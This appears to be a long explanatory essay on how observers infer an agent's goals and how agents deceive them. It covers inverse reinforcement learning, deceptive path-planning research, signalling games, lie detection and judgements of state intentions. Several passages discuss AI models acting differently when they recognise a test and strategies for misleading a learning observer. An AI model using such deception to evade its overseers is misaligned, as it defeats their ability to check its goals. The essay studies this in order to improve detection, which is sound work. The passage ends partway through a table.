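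These principles rule out the reversed Karl, who has desires that nobody should have and does everything he can to frustrate them. They are less decisive about the card player. Rationalisation suggests that the player is losing on purpose, since that makes each move sensible, while Charity may suggest that the player wants to win, as most players do. Lewis accepted that beliefs and desires could be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies every principle, and mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

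Lewis takes the principles from common sense and thinks they help define what beliefs and desires are. On his view, if nothing about Karl fits them even roughly, Karl has no beliefs or desires. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles "normative assumptions" and say the observer brings them to the evidence. They argue that an observer whose assumptions don't suit the agent can be confidently wrong about what the agent wants.

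Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its actions might not settle what it wants. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that, in the decision theory Lewis and Davidson relied on, an agent's choices generally fix only the product of the probability it assigns to an outcome and the value it places on that outcome. An outcome that the agent considers 20% likely and values at 10 has the same product as one it considers 50% likely and values at 4. An interpreter might therefore be unable to tell from someone's choices whether they think snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen.

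Other decision theories determine beliefs more precisely, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson found that each either demands more consistency than real people have or requires information that the interpreter could not get from physical facts alone. Davidson had compared the remaining indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison fits only a change of units, because both scales always rank the temperatures of two cities in the same order.

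### Using what is known about people

Even so, people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say that the student wanted to meet the deadline and underestimated the work. The behaviour alone would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to be even later. Most people dismiss the second explanation because they know that students like to meet deadlines and that people underestimate how long things take.

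An irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows their specific bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who has to pass near a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would stay away whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour would not show which one that was. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

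But the wrong assumption can lead to badly wrong inferences. An observer who thinks that the student has a weakness for short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing all night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this did not rule out the reversed explanation, so they needed another assumption. One version of their method assumed that the person planned close to optimally, and another assumed that the observer already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

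They tested both versions on simulated agents with known biases. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The experiment supports using psychologists' knowledge of human biases where it is available. Even the data-driven method needed an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it.

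### Watching the agent in many environments

Another reply is that an observer who sees an agent in only one environment should expect to be uncertain about what it wants. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. Some reward functions differ only in their units or starting point, like prices in pounds and pence, and would lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Others would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one the observer chose.

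In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, that lies on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that it also values y.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment needs few experiments to measure how much an agent values different situations. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of situations in a knockout tournament to find the ones it values most and least. For every other situation, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. The odds at which the agent switches show where the situation lies between the two. Each experiment can test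 many situations at once, so measuring 100 situations to within 1% of the full range takes about 21 experiments.

Real observers seldom have this much control, and even with it, the method assumes that the agent behaves optimally. A perfectly anti-rational agent with the reversed reward function would make the same choices as an optimal agent in all 21 experiments, so the observer's ranking of what the agent values could be either correct or exactly reversed.

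Other ambiguities remain even when the agent is rational. Suppose an agent receives a bonus whenever it makes progress and loses the same amount whenever it slips back. In symbols, the new reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action, γ is how much the agent discounts the next step, and Φ assigns any number to each situation. When the observer adds up the rewards along a path, the bonuses cancel except for one term that depends on where the agent started. That term is the same for every plan, so the agent's behaviour does not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no amount of data about the agent's behaviour in a fixed environment can remove this ambiguity. Someone who cares only about emptying bank accounts can therefore act exactly like someone who also enjoys every step of the break-in.

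Motives are also harder to infer when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the agent treats the action as worth 5. A and B may be worth 5 each, or one may be worth 10 and the other nothing. If the action starts leading to A every time, the observer can't predict whether the agent will still want to take it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's effects change, a reward function that fits all the earlier behaviour may assign almost any new value to the action.

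More variety can help. If another action leads to A 80% of the time and to B otherwise, and the agent treats it as worth 8, then A must be worth 10 and B nothing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result, proved in 2022. When environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what an observer learns from them carries over to new environments, even if the reward function remains partly unknown.

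### Predicting without a unique answer

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result. For example, the maintainer can refuse to hand over the release password without knowing whether the contributor would enjoy the break-in.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict when several accounts of an agent fit its behaviour. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows that it is trying to maximise patients' health. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works on ordinary patients. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Its past choices are consistent with two beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease,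 and it would choose opposite treatments depending on which belief it holds.

Bellot and colleagues calculate that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the system sees in the second treatment could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. When the whole range lies on one side of zero, the observer can be certain which treatment the system will reject, without knowing exactly what it believes. This is more likely if the new condition was already common among the patients the system was trained on. However, the result assumes that the observer knows the system's goal and that the system is competent, and Armstrong and Mindermann question both assumptions.

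### When the agent is an AI system or a team

What people know about one another is less useful for interpreting an AI system. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because interpreting a person also depends on facts about others of the same kind. It is unclear what kind an AI system belongs to. It may write like a person without sharing human needs or making human mistakes.

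*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office without their keycard and says they left it at home. A colleague can safely infer that the person believes this, because it is obvious what the person wants. But researchers are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model.

Observers also can't assume that an agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a language model agent in a simple grid world where the researchers knew the best action at every point. It found a gap between what the agent believed and what it did. An observer who assumed there was no such gap could therefore infer the wrong goal.

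AI systems are in some ways easier than humans to observe in many environments, because a developer can run the same model thousands of times and change its situation between runs. But *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models that behave identically throughout an evaluation may still behave differently outside it. Amin and Singh's method requires the agent to pursue the same goal in every environment, which an AI system that treats tests as a special case would not do.

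The biggest advantage with AI systems is that observers can look inside them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as the parts of the program meant what their names suggested.

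Lewis thought that nobody could have such complete knowledge of Karl in real life. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers can come close with an AI system, since they can record nearly everything it computes. He adds that they don't yet have broad and reliable methods for turning those records into a list of the system's beliefs and goals. Someone who sees only the system's actions, like the maintainer, has no such records.

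A team of people and AI systems creates a different problem, because it may not have a single planner. Suppose a person handles nine cases in ten and always picks option 1, while an AI system handles the rest and always picks option 2. The team picks option 1 nine times in ten, so the noisy-choice model would describe it as one agent that prefers option 1 and sometimes picks option 2 by mistake. No such agent exists, and the model's prediction would fail if the person went on holiday and the AI system handled every case.

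## What changes when the agent wants to mislead the observer?

An agent that knows how an observer infers goals can use the same method to predict what the observer would conclude from each available action, then choose actions that lead to the wrong conclusion. Computer scientists call this deceptive planning.

### Staying deceptive for as long as possible

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five places. Someone watching the route will send an assassin ahead once the destination seems clear. They call a step deceptive if, at that point, the watcher thinks some false destination is at least as likely as the real one, and truthful otherwise. An agent can therefore take deceptive steps without lying or going out of its way. For example, every step along a road that leads equally directly to two places is deceptive.

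The definition covers both hiding a goal and suggesting a false one. If the convoy hides its goal, the watcher doesn't know where to send the assassin but may still guess correctly. If the convoy suggests a false goal, the watcher sends the assassin to the wrong place. The contributor does both by hiding the deleted verification step among formatting changes and adding a cheerful note about speed.

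The last deceptive point is the final step at which some false goal looks at least as likely as the real one. After that, the observer correctly judges the real goal most likely. Masters and Sardina judge a deceptive path by how close this point is to the real goal. They don't count the steps before it, because an agent could keep an observer guessing forever by walking in circles and never reach the goal.

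There is a limit to how close the point can be. Let a be the cost of the best route from the start to the real goal, b the cost of the best route from the start to a decoy, and c the cost of travelling between the two. Suppose the agent is somewhere on the way from the decoy to the real goal, with a distance r left to go. For each goal, the observer takes the cost of getting there from the agent's current position and subtracts the cost of getting there from the start. This gives r − a for the real goal and (c − r) − b for the decoy. The goals look equally likely when these are the same, which happens at

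r = (a + c − b) / 2

If the real goal and the decoy are each 10 minutes from the start and 6 minutes from each other, r is 3. Once the agent is less than 3 minutes from its real goal, no route can use that decoy to hide it. A decoy only 2 minutes from the real goal would reduce r to 1, so a deceptive agent benefits from having an innocent goal close to the harmful one. For example, someone who wants to weaken a program's update check would benefit from having a legitimate reason to edit the update code.

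Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 route-finding problems, using maps from video games. Going straight to a decoy and then on to the real goal was deceptive all the way to the limit, but these paths were 74% longer than the shortest ones. A program that searched for the shortest path with no truthful steps before the limit was equally deceptive, with paths only 15% longer. An observer looking for strange detours might not notice anything odd about such a path. Even the shortest paths, which were not designed to deceive, were deceptive halfway to the limit in 40% of cases.

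However, these paths were designed to fool an observer who uses a known formula and doesn't expect deception. A person who sees a traveller reach a decoy and keep walking knows immediately that it was not the destination, but the formula still rates the decoy as the most likely destination for a while.

People can still have trouble identifying an agent's goal when they expect deception. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 69 people to judge where agents were heading, and told them that the agents might be misleading. Participants identified the real goal less reliably when the agent was deceptive than when it was honest, although they improved the longer they watched. One deceptive agent kept as many goals plausible as it could, and the other mixed honest moves with irrational ones. The second agent's goal was harder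 to identify, but the agent was worse at achieving it.

Groups can use the same tactics. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) examines a team that must divide its members among several locations while an adversary tries to predict the split. In a study with 320 participants, the team could mislead people by exaggerating its movement towards a decoy or by keeping its movements ambiguous. Participants also tended to expect the team to go somewhere near its starting point, which helps a team whose real target is farther away.

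An agent can mislead one observer while informing another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a truck that will deliver two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer can look up which factory a package came from, but an enemy can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows which two it is delivering, while the enemy still has to consider all six possible pairs. To plan this, the agent has to know what each observer can see.

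### When the observer learns

Most of this research assumes an observer who never changes. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example, models several agents that plan a short stretch at a time and adapt, but its observer only watches and expects every agent to take the best path. A real adversary who sees the same agent repeatedly can learn its habits.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested how an agent can mislead an observer that learns from each round. In each round, the agent crossed a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares to reach one of five possible goals. The observer was a neural network, which the researchers first trained on honest shortest paths. It saw 40% to 60% of the agent's path and estimated how likely each goal was. It was then updated using the whole path and the true goal.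 The agent received the observer's estimates and could also adjust its strategy. Each run lasted 400 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

Liu and colleagues' method of keeping several goals plausible worked well at first, because the observer had seen little deception. But it produced much the same paths every time, and the observer learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted after every round also became easier to read, because it was always responding to the observer's last estimate, and the observer had learned more by the next round.

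Cao and colleagues' own method also revised the agent's starting strategy every two rounds to anticipate how the observer would learn. Throughout the 400 rounds, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability with this method than with any other. The agent's paths were slightly longer and kept changing. In a second test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but caught this one least often.

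The experiment suggests that a long record helps an observer much less if the agent keeps changing its methods. But it gave both sides information that they often lack in practice. The observer learned the true goal after every round, whereas an investigator may never find out what an attacker wanted. The agent saw the observer's estimates, which a careful investigator would keep private. The observer also updated using only the latest path, and one that used the whole record might have done better.

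### How much good conduct reveals

Game theorists study a simpler version of the problem in signalling games. One player knows its own type, such as benign or hostile, and the other sees only the first player's actions. An action reveals the player's type if the two types act differently, which is called separating, but the observer learns nothing about the type if both act the same way, which is called pooling.

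Suppose 20% of the contributors to a software project are hostile. Benign contributors always behave well, and hostile ones imitate them with probability m. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a contributor who has behaved well is hostile is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

If m is 1, every hostile contributor behaves well, and the chance that a well-behaved contributor is hostile is still 20%. If m is 0.25, that chance falls to about 6%. The more often hostile agents imitate good conduct, the less an observer can learn from it. Bad conduct is conclusive in this example because only hostile contributors behave badly.

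Whether a long record of good conduct is much more reassuring than a single good act depends on why m is 0.25. If every hostile contributor has a one in four chance of behaving well each time, ten good changes in a row reduce the chance of hostility to about one in four million. But if a quarter of hostile contributors always behave well until they get the release password, and the rest never behave well, the first good change reduces the chance to 6% and the next nine make no difference. Someone looking only at the ten good changes can't tell which is true.

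### Signals that are too expensive to fake

Hostile agents will imitate good conduct if they gain more from it than they lose. An observer can ask for something that hostile agents would lose more by doing than benign ones would, to tell the two apart.

Suppose being trusted is worth 3 to either type of agent, and sending a certain signal costs a benign agent 1 and a hostile agent 5. If the observer trusts only agents that send it, a benign agent gains 2 by sending it, while a hostile agent would lose 2. Benign agents send the signal, hostile ones don't, and the observer can tell them apart. This works as long as

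cost to a benign agent < value of trust < cost to a hostile agent

A signal that cost both types 5 would be useless, because neither would send it. The condition can also fail if hostile agents value trust more than benign ones do. A hostile contributor who values access to thousands of computers at 6 would send a signal that costs 5, for a net gain of 1. Projects that grant more valuable access therefore need signals that cost more to fake.

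The economist Michael Spence applied this reasoning to education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). *Signaling, Screening, and Information* describes a model of this kind, in which employers can see how much education people have but not how productive they are, and each year of education costs one group more than the other. Employers can therefore separate the groups by requiring the right number of years. If the costs in our example also rise in proportion to the size of the signal, the observer can ask for a signal between 0.6 and 3 times the original size. A hostile agent would break even at 0.6 times, and a benign one at 3 times.

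Cheap AI labour can stop this from working. Suppose the signal is a year of fixing minor bugs. A benign contributor uses the program and wants it to work, so the year costs them only 1. An attacker gets nothing else out of the work, so it costs them 5. If an AI agent can do all the work for either of them at a cost of 0.2, both will send the signal. If the maintainer asks for ten times as much work, it costs 2 and both will still send it. At twenty times as much, it costs 4 and neither will. No amount of work separates the two types, because it costs them both the same.

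Something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with written proposals. Before language models were widely used, workers who put more effort into a proposal tended to tailor it better to the job and were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26. After language models spread, employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written proposals revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

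*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same site after it introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. The correlation between how tailored a proposal was and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals workers had written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which ones those were. Employers relied more on workers' reputations on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

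These studies are about ability, and workers who used the tool were not necessarily hiding anything. But a maintainer who judges strangers by the care they put into their messages faces the same problem. A work history is harder to fake quickly, although an attacker whose AI agent can do the work can build one over time. Another option is to require a deposit that contributors lose if their change turns out to be malicious. AI labour doesn't make the deposit cheaper for attackers, but the deposit deters them only if they expect to be caught.

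### Learning from the deceivers who failed

An observer who wants to learn what deception looks like needs examples, but most known examples come from deceivers who were caught, and they may be quite different from those who were not.

Suppose there are a hundred hostile contributors, 50 careless and 50 careful. Existing checks catch 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, so the known attackers are 45 careless people and 5 careful ones. A new detector spots 80% of careless attackers and 20% of careful ones. It would find 37 of the 50 known attackers, or 74%, but only 50% of all hundred.

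The project's records list the other 50 attackers as honest. Of these, 45 are careful, so a detector trained on the records would learn to classify careful attackers as honest.

Cao and colleagues' observer didn't have this problem, because it learned the truth about every path, including those that had fooled it. Researchers can also get complete records by telling people or AI models to deceive, as in many laboratory studies of lie detection. But someone who lies because a researcher asked them to may not behave like someone who lies with a lot to lose.

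Testing is also difficult because agents can prepare for a test once they know how it works. Masters and Sardina's deceptive agent uses the observer's formula to search for a path that defeats it. Cao and colleagues' agent didn't need to know how the observer worked, because it could learn from the observer's estimates. A maintainer who explains in detail why they rejected a change helps honest contributors improve, but also teaches attackers what to avoid. An AI model may likewise behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

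A pass on a well-known test is therefore like good conduct when m is close to 1. It should hardly change the observer's mind, though a failure is still informative. Observers can make it harder for the agent to prepare by keeping some tests secret or changing them often, but then outsiders cannot check whether the tests are good.

### Making goals show earlier

An observer who controls the environment can also change it so that agents with different goals have to act differently sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take on a best path to its goal while still being on a best path to another goal.

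Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one for domestic flights and one for international. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier makes them turn at the first step, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without lengthening anyone's walk.

To calculate this number, a planning program simulates two agents heading for different goals and gives them a small reward for every step they take together. The reward is too small to justify a detour, so the agents stay together for exactly as long as their best paths allow. The program then looks for actions to forbid along those two paths, since forbidding any other action would leave the number unchanged. It rejects any change that lengthens the best path to a goal. Keren and colleagues tried this on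 problems from four domains, with a limit of 30 minutes each, and found an improvement in between 9% and 47% of them, depending on the domain. Some searches ran out of time, so more improvements may have been possible.

The maintainer could do something similar by requiring contributors to submit any change to the update code separately from other edits. This would add very little work for honest contributors, and an attacker could no longer hide the deletion in a large reformatting.

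The original method assumes that agents always take a best path and that the observer sees every step, but later papers relax these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* covers agents that stray from the best path, whether on purpose or by mistake. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers steps the observer can't see, and improves the environment by choosing where to put sensors. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) considers opening blocked paths as well as closing open ones. Whoever controls the environment can also use these methods to conceal goals, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes this among its aims.

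Masters and Sardina point out that redesigning an environment can even make deception easier. Before the barrier went up, a passenger had to walk four steps to look like a domestic traveller. With the barrier in place, a passenger can give that impression with their first step and then double back.

Their formula for the last deceptive point suggests a remedy. When both places were 10 minutes from the start and 6 minutes apart, a deceptive agent could conceal its goal until it was 3 minutes away. Suppose a wall lengthens the trip between the two places to 14 minutes without affecting the routes from the start. The limit then rises to 7 minutes, so the observer has more than twice as long to react. Reaching the real goal by way of the decoy would also take 24 minutes instead of 16. A barrier that makes honest agents easier to read is therefore much more useful if it also lengthens the trip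 between the possible goals.

A redesign can't separate agents whose best plans remain the same under it. An attacker and a hired auditor might both propose deleting the verification step, and both would want the maintainer to accept the change. The project could tell them apart by asking auditors to describe their plans in advance to someone other than the maintainer. An auditor could easily do this, but an attacker who did it would reveal the plan. It is harder to think of a rule that would separate an attacker who wants the users' savings from one who wants revenge on the maintainer, because both need the same access and may act identically until they have it.

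## How well is intent judged in people, states and companies?

When two motives would produce the same actions, an observer can still ask the agent which one it has. Courts, employers and governments often ask, and then must decide whether to believe the answer.

### Detecting lies

Suppose the maintainer asks each contributor over a video call what they are trying to do. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges had to decide on the spot, without training or equipment, whether a stranger was lying. Usually half the statements were true, so guessing would have given 50%. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

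In the earlier example, 20% of contributors were hostile. If the maintainer calls each of them to ask whether they mean any harm, and judges the answers as well as the average person, 47% of the hostile contributors and 39% of the honest ones will seem to be lying. A contributor who seems to be lying is then 23% likely to be hostile, and one who seems truthful is 18% likely to be, so the calls barely change the maintainer's initial estimate of 20%.

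*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that people's 54% accuracy at telling lies from truths is far too consistent to be luck. But accuracy this close to chance is not much use for judging whether a particular statement is a lie.

Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people, and that confident judges were no more accurate than less confident ones. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals with a special talent for it. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have managed. In a newer experiment, reported in *It's the deceiver, not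 the receiver* (2018), 117 judges averaged 55.7% accuracy. The experiment could not reliably separate good judges from bad ones, but some of the people they watched were consistently easier to judge than others.

People trying to detect lies mostly respond to the right signs, but the signs are weak. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying. The two were fairly closely related, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in separate analyses. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concluded that decades of research had found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and that the popular theory about fleeting facial expressions had no scientific support.

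This suggests observers should try to make liars and honest people behave more differently, instead of studying faces more closely. For example, the maintainer could ask for a detail that an honest contributor would know and a dishonest one would have to invent.

Researchers know less about how well people detect lies about future plans. In one experiment in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers did worse than chance. The paper cites only two earlier studies known to have used human observers for this. One reported about 70% accuracy from interview transcripts, and the other more than 75%, but with only two observers.

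### The polygraph and rare spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on whether polygraphs can identify spies among government employees. Fear of seeming deceptive affects these responses, but honest people feel that fear too. The review cites evidence that truthful people may respond like liars if others believe they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

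The reviewers based their accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of specific incidents and most using mock crimes. They concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the person has not trained to beat the test. They expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening, where an examiner asks general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. Even an honest employee may be unsure of the answer, and a trained spy might be able to control their responses.

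The reviewers then imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. They assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported and would rate a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
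|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

With the first threshold, the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who does. For spies to make up half of those who fail, the test would have to fail only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees and still catch 8 spies.

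The same test would be much more useful to a detective who already had good reason to suspect someone. If half the people tested were guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty. Interpreting a test result therefore requires an estimate of how common hostile intent is, which investigators often don't have.

Repeating the test helps only if its mistakes are independent. If they were, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both tests. But someone who failed because they were anxious would probably be anxious again. Doctors can follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It recommended that agencies not rely on polygraph screening to identify spies, although it thought the test could deter people who believed in it or prompt them to confess.

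### Can states read one another's intentions?

Governments have an even harder task because they want to know what another state will do years from now. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that great powers can't be confident about this. Rosato's summary of the argument, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), notes that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and that these people have reasons to lie about them. A peaceful state may try to look aggressive to deter attackers, and an aggressive one may try to look peaceful.

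Rosato also rejects the indirect evidence that other scholars rely on. Knowing a state's goals doesn't reveal its plans, because a state that only wants security may seek it by destroying its rivals. Goals are also hard to establish, and historians who have the documents still debate whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance in Europe. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Even a government that learned another's current plans would not know what the next leader would want.

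Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd were among the scholars who responded in *Correspondence: Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Both had argued earlier that states can show peaceful intentions through costly signals, such as giving up weapons useful for conquest. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes call the main objection to this argument a "Goldilocks problem". If cooperating is dangerous, peaceful states won't risk it, and if it is safe, hostile states will do it too.

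Kydd's answer is a game with two rounds, the first usually less important than the second. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a benign state gets 2 points if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. A hostile state gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploitation. Either type loses 1 if the other side exploits it, and both sides get 0 if neither cooperates.

Suppose each state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. The table shows the total each type can expect from both rounds if other benign states cooperate in the first round, other hostile states don't, and benign states cooperate in the second round only with a state that cooperated in the first.

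| Importance of the first round relative to the second | Benign state cooperates first | Benign state refuses | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the first round is worth 0.2, benign and non-benign states both do better by cooperating, so cooperation does not reliably show that a state is benign. When the round is worth 1, neither type cooperates. At 0.5, only a benign state gains by cooperating, so cooperation shows that the state is benign.

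When t, the initial chance that the other state is benign, is below one half, the first round separates the two types if its importance lies between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t). This range always exists, which supports Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But it narrows as trust falls, from 0.4 to 0.67 when t is 20% to only 0.1 to 0.11 when t is 5%. Governments would find it very hard to hit a range that narrow.

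Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round was moderately important. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, remained quite uncertain even after the best signals, and had more trouble when initial trust was low. Laboratory players risk far less than governments do, but the results suggest that costly signals provide useful but inconclusive evidence of intent. Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty to demand. A government that raises its estimate that a rival is peaceful from 20% to 60% has learned a lot, though Rosato could fairly say that it still can't be confident.

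### What leaders and intelligence services notice

A signal of intent works only if the observer treats it as evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. It found that leaders and intelligence services relied on different evidence about the same adversary.

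Leaders gave a lot of weight to personal impressions. Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and repeatedly cited these meetings as a reason to believe Soviet aims had changed. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, a sacrifice for the Soviet Union, also helped persuade him. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, did not think the withdrawal proved that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive plans. Reagan's trust in his impression of Gorbachev may have served him well. Neville Chamberlain and other British leaders also relied on their impressions of Hitler and on his private assurances, and trusting a personal impression helped mislead Chamberlain.

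Intelligence services mostly judged intent by counting weapons. In April 1938, the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they generally assumed that it would not risk war with Britain until it was ready. But Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American reports, which used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

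The study shows that two observers can disagree about an agent's aims because they began with different expectations or had different kinds of evidence. It was not designed to test which observers were right, since that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders intended.

Scholars without access to summits or secret reports often study public statements. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that China's aims are limited and mainly concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected that this data shows only what China says it wants. In the same exchange, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms that Beijing usually uses to attack it. Public statements are useful evidence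 of what a government wants its people to believe, but they can't show on their own whether the government believes it too.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, and to underestimate the role of accidents, confusion and disagreements between departments. For example, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. In Washington it looked like Moscow had decided to escalate, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval. An observer who asks what "the Soviet Union" wanted assumes that a single plan lay behind the act.

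### How criminal law grades a state of mind

Criminal courts have to reach a verdict even when a defendant's exact state of mind is unclear. Grading states of mind makes this easier, because prosecutors need to prove only the grade that the offence requires. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, has four grades. Suppose a contributor deletes a verification step and thieves use the opening to steal from users.

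| Grade | What it requires | The contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to bring about the result | Deletes the step so that thieves can rob users |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the result is practically certain | Wants a faster program and knows that thieves will rob users |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the step protects users but deletes it anyway |
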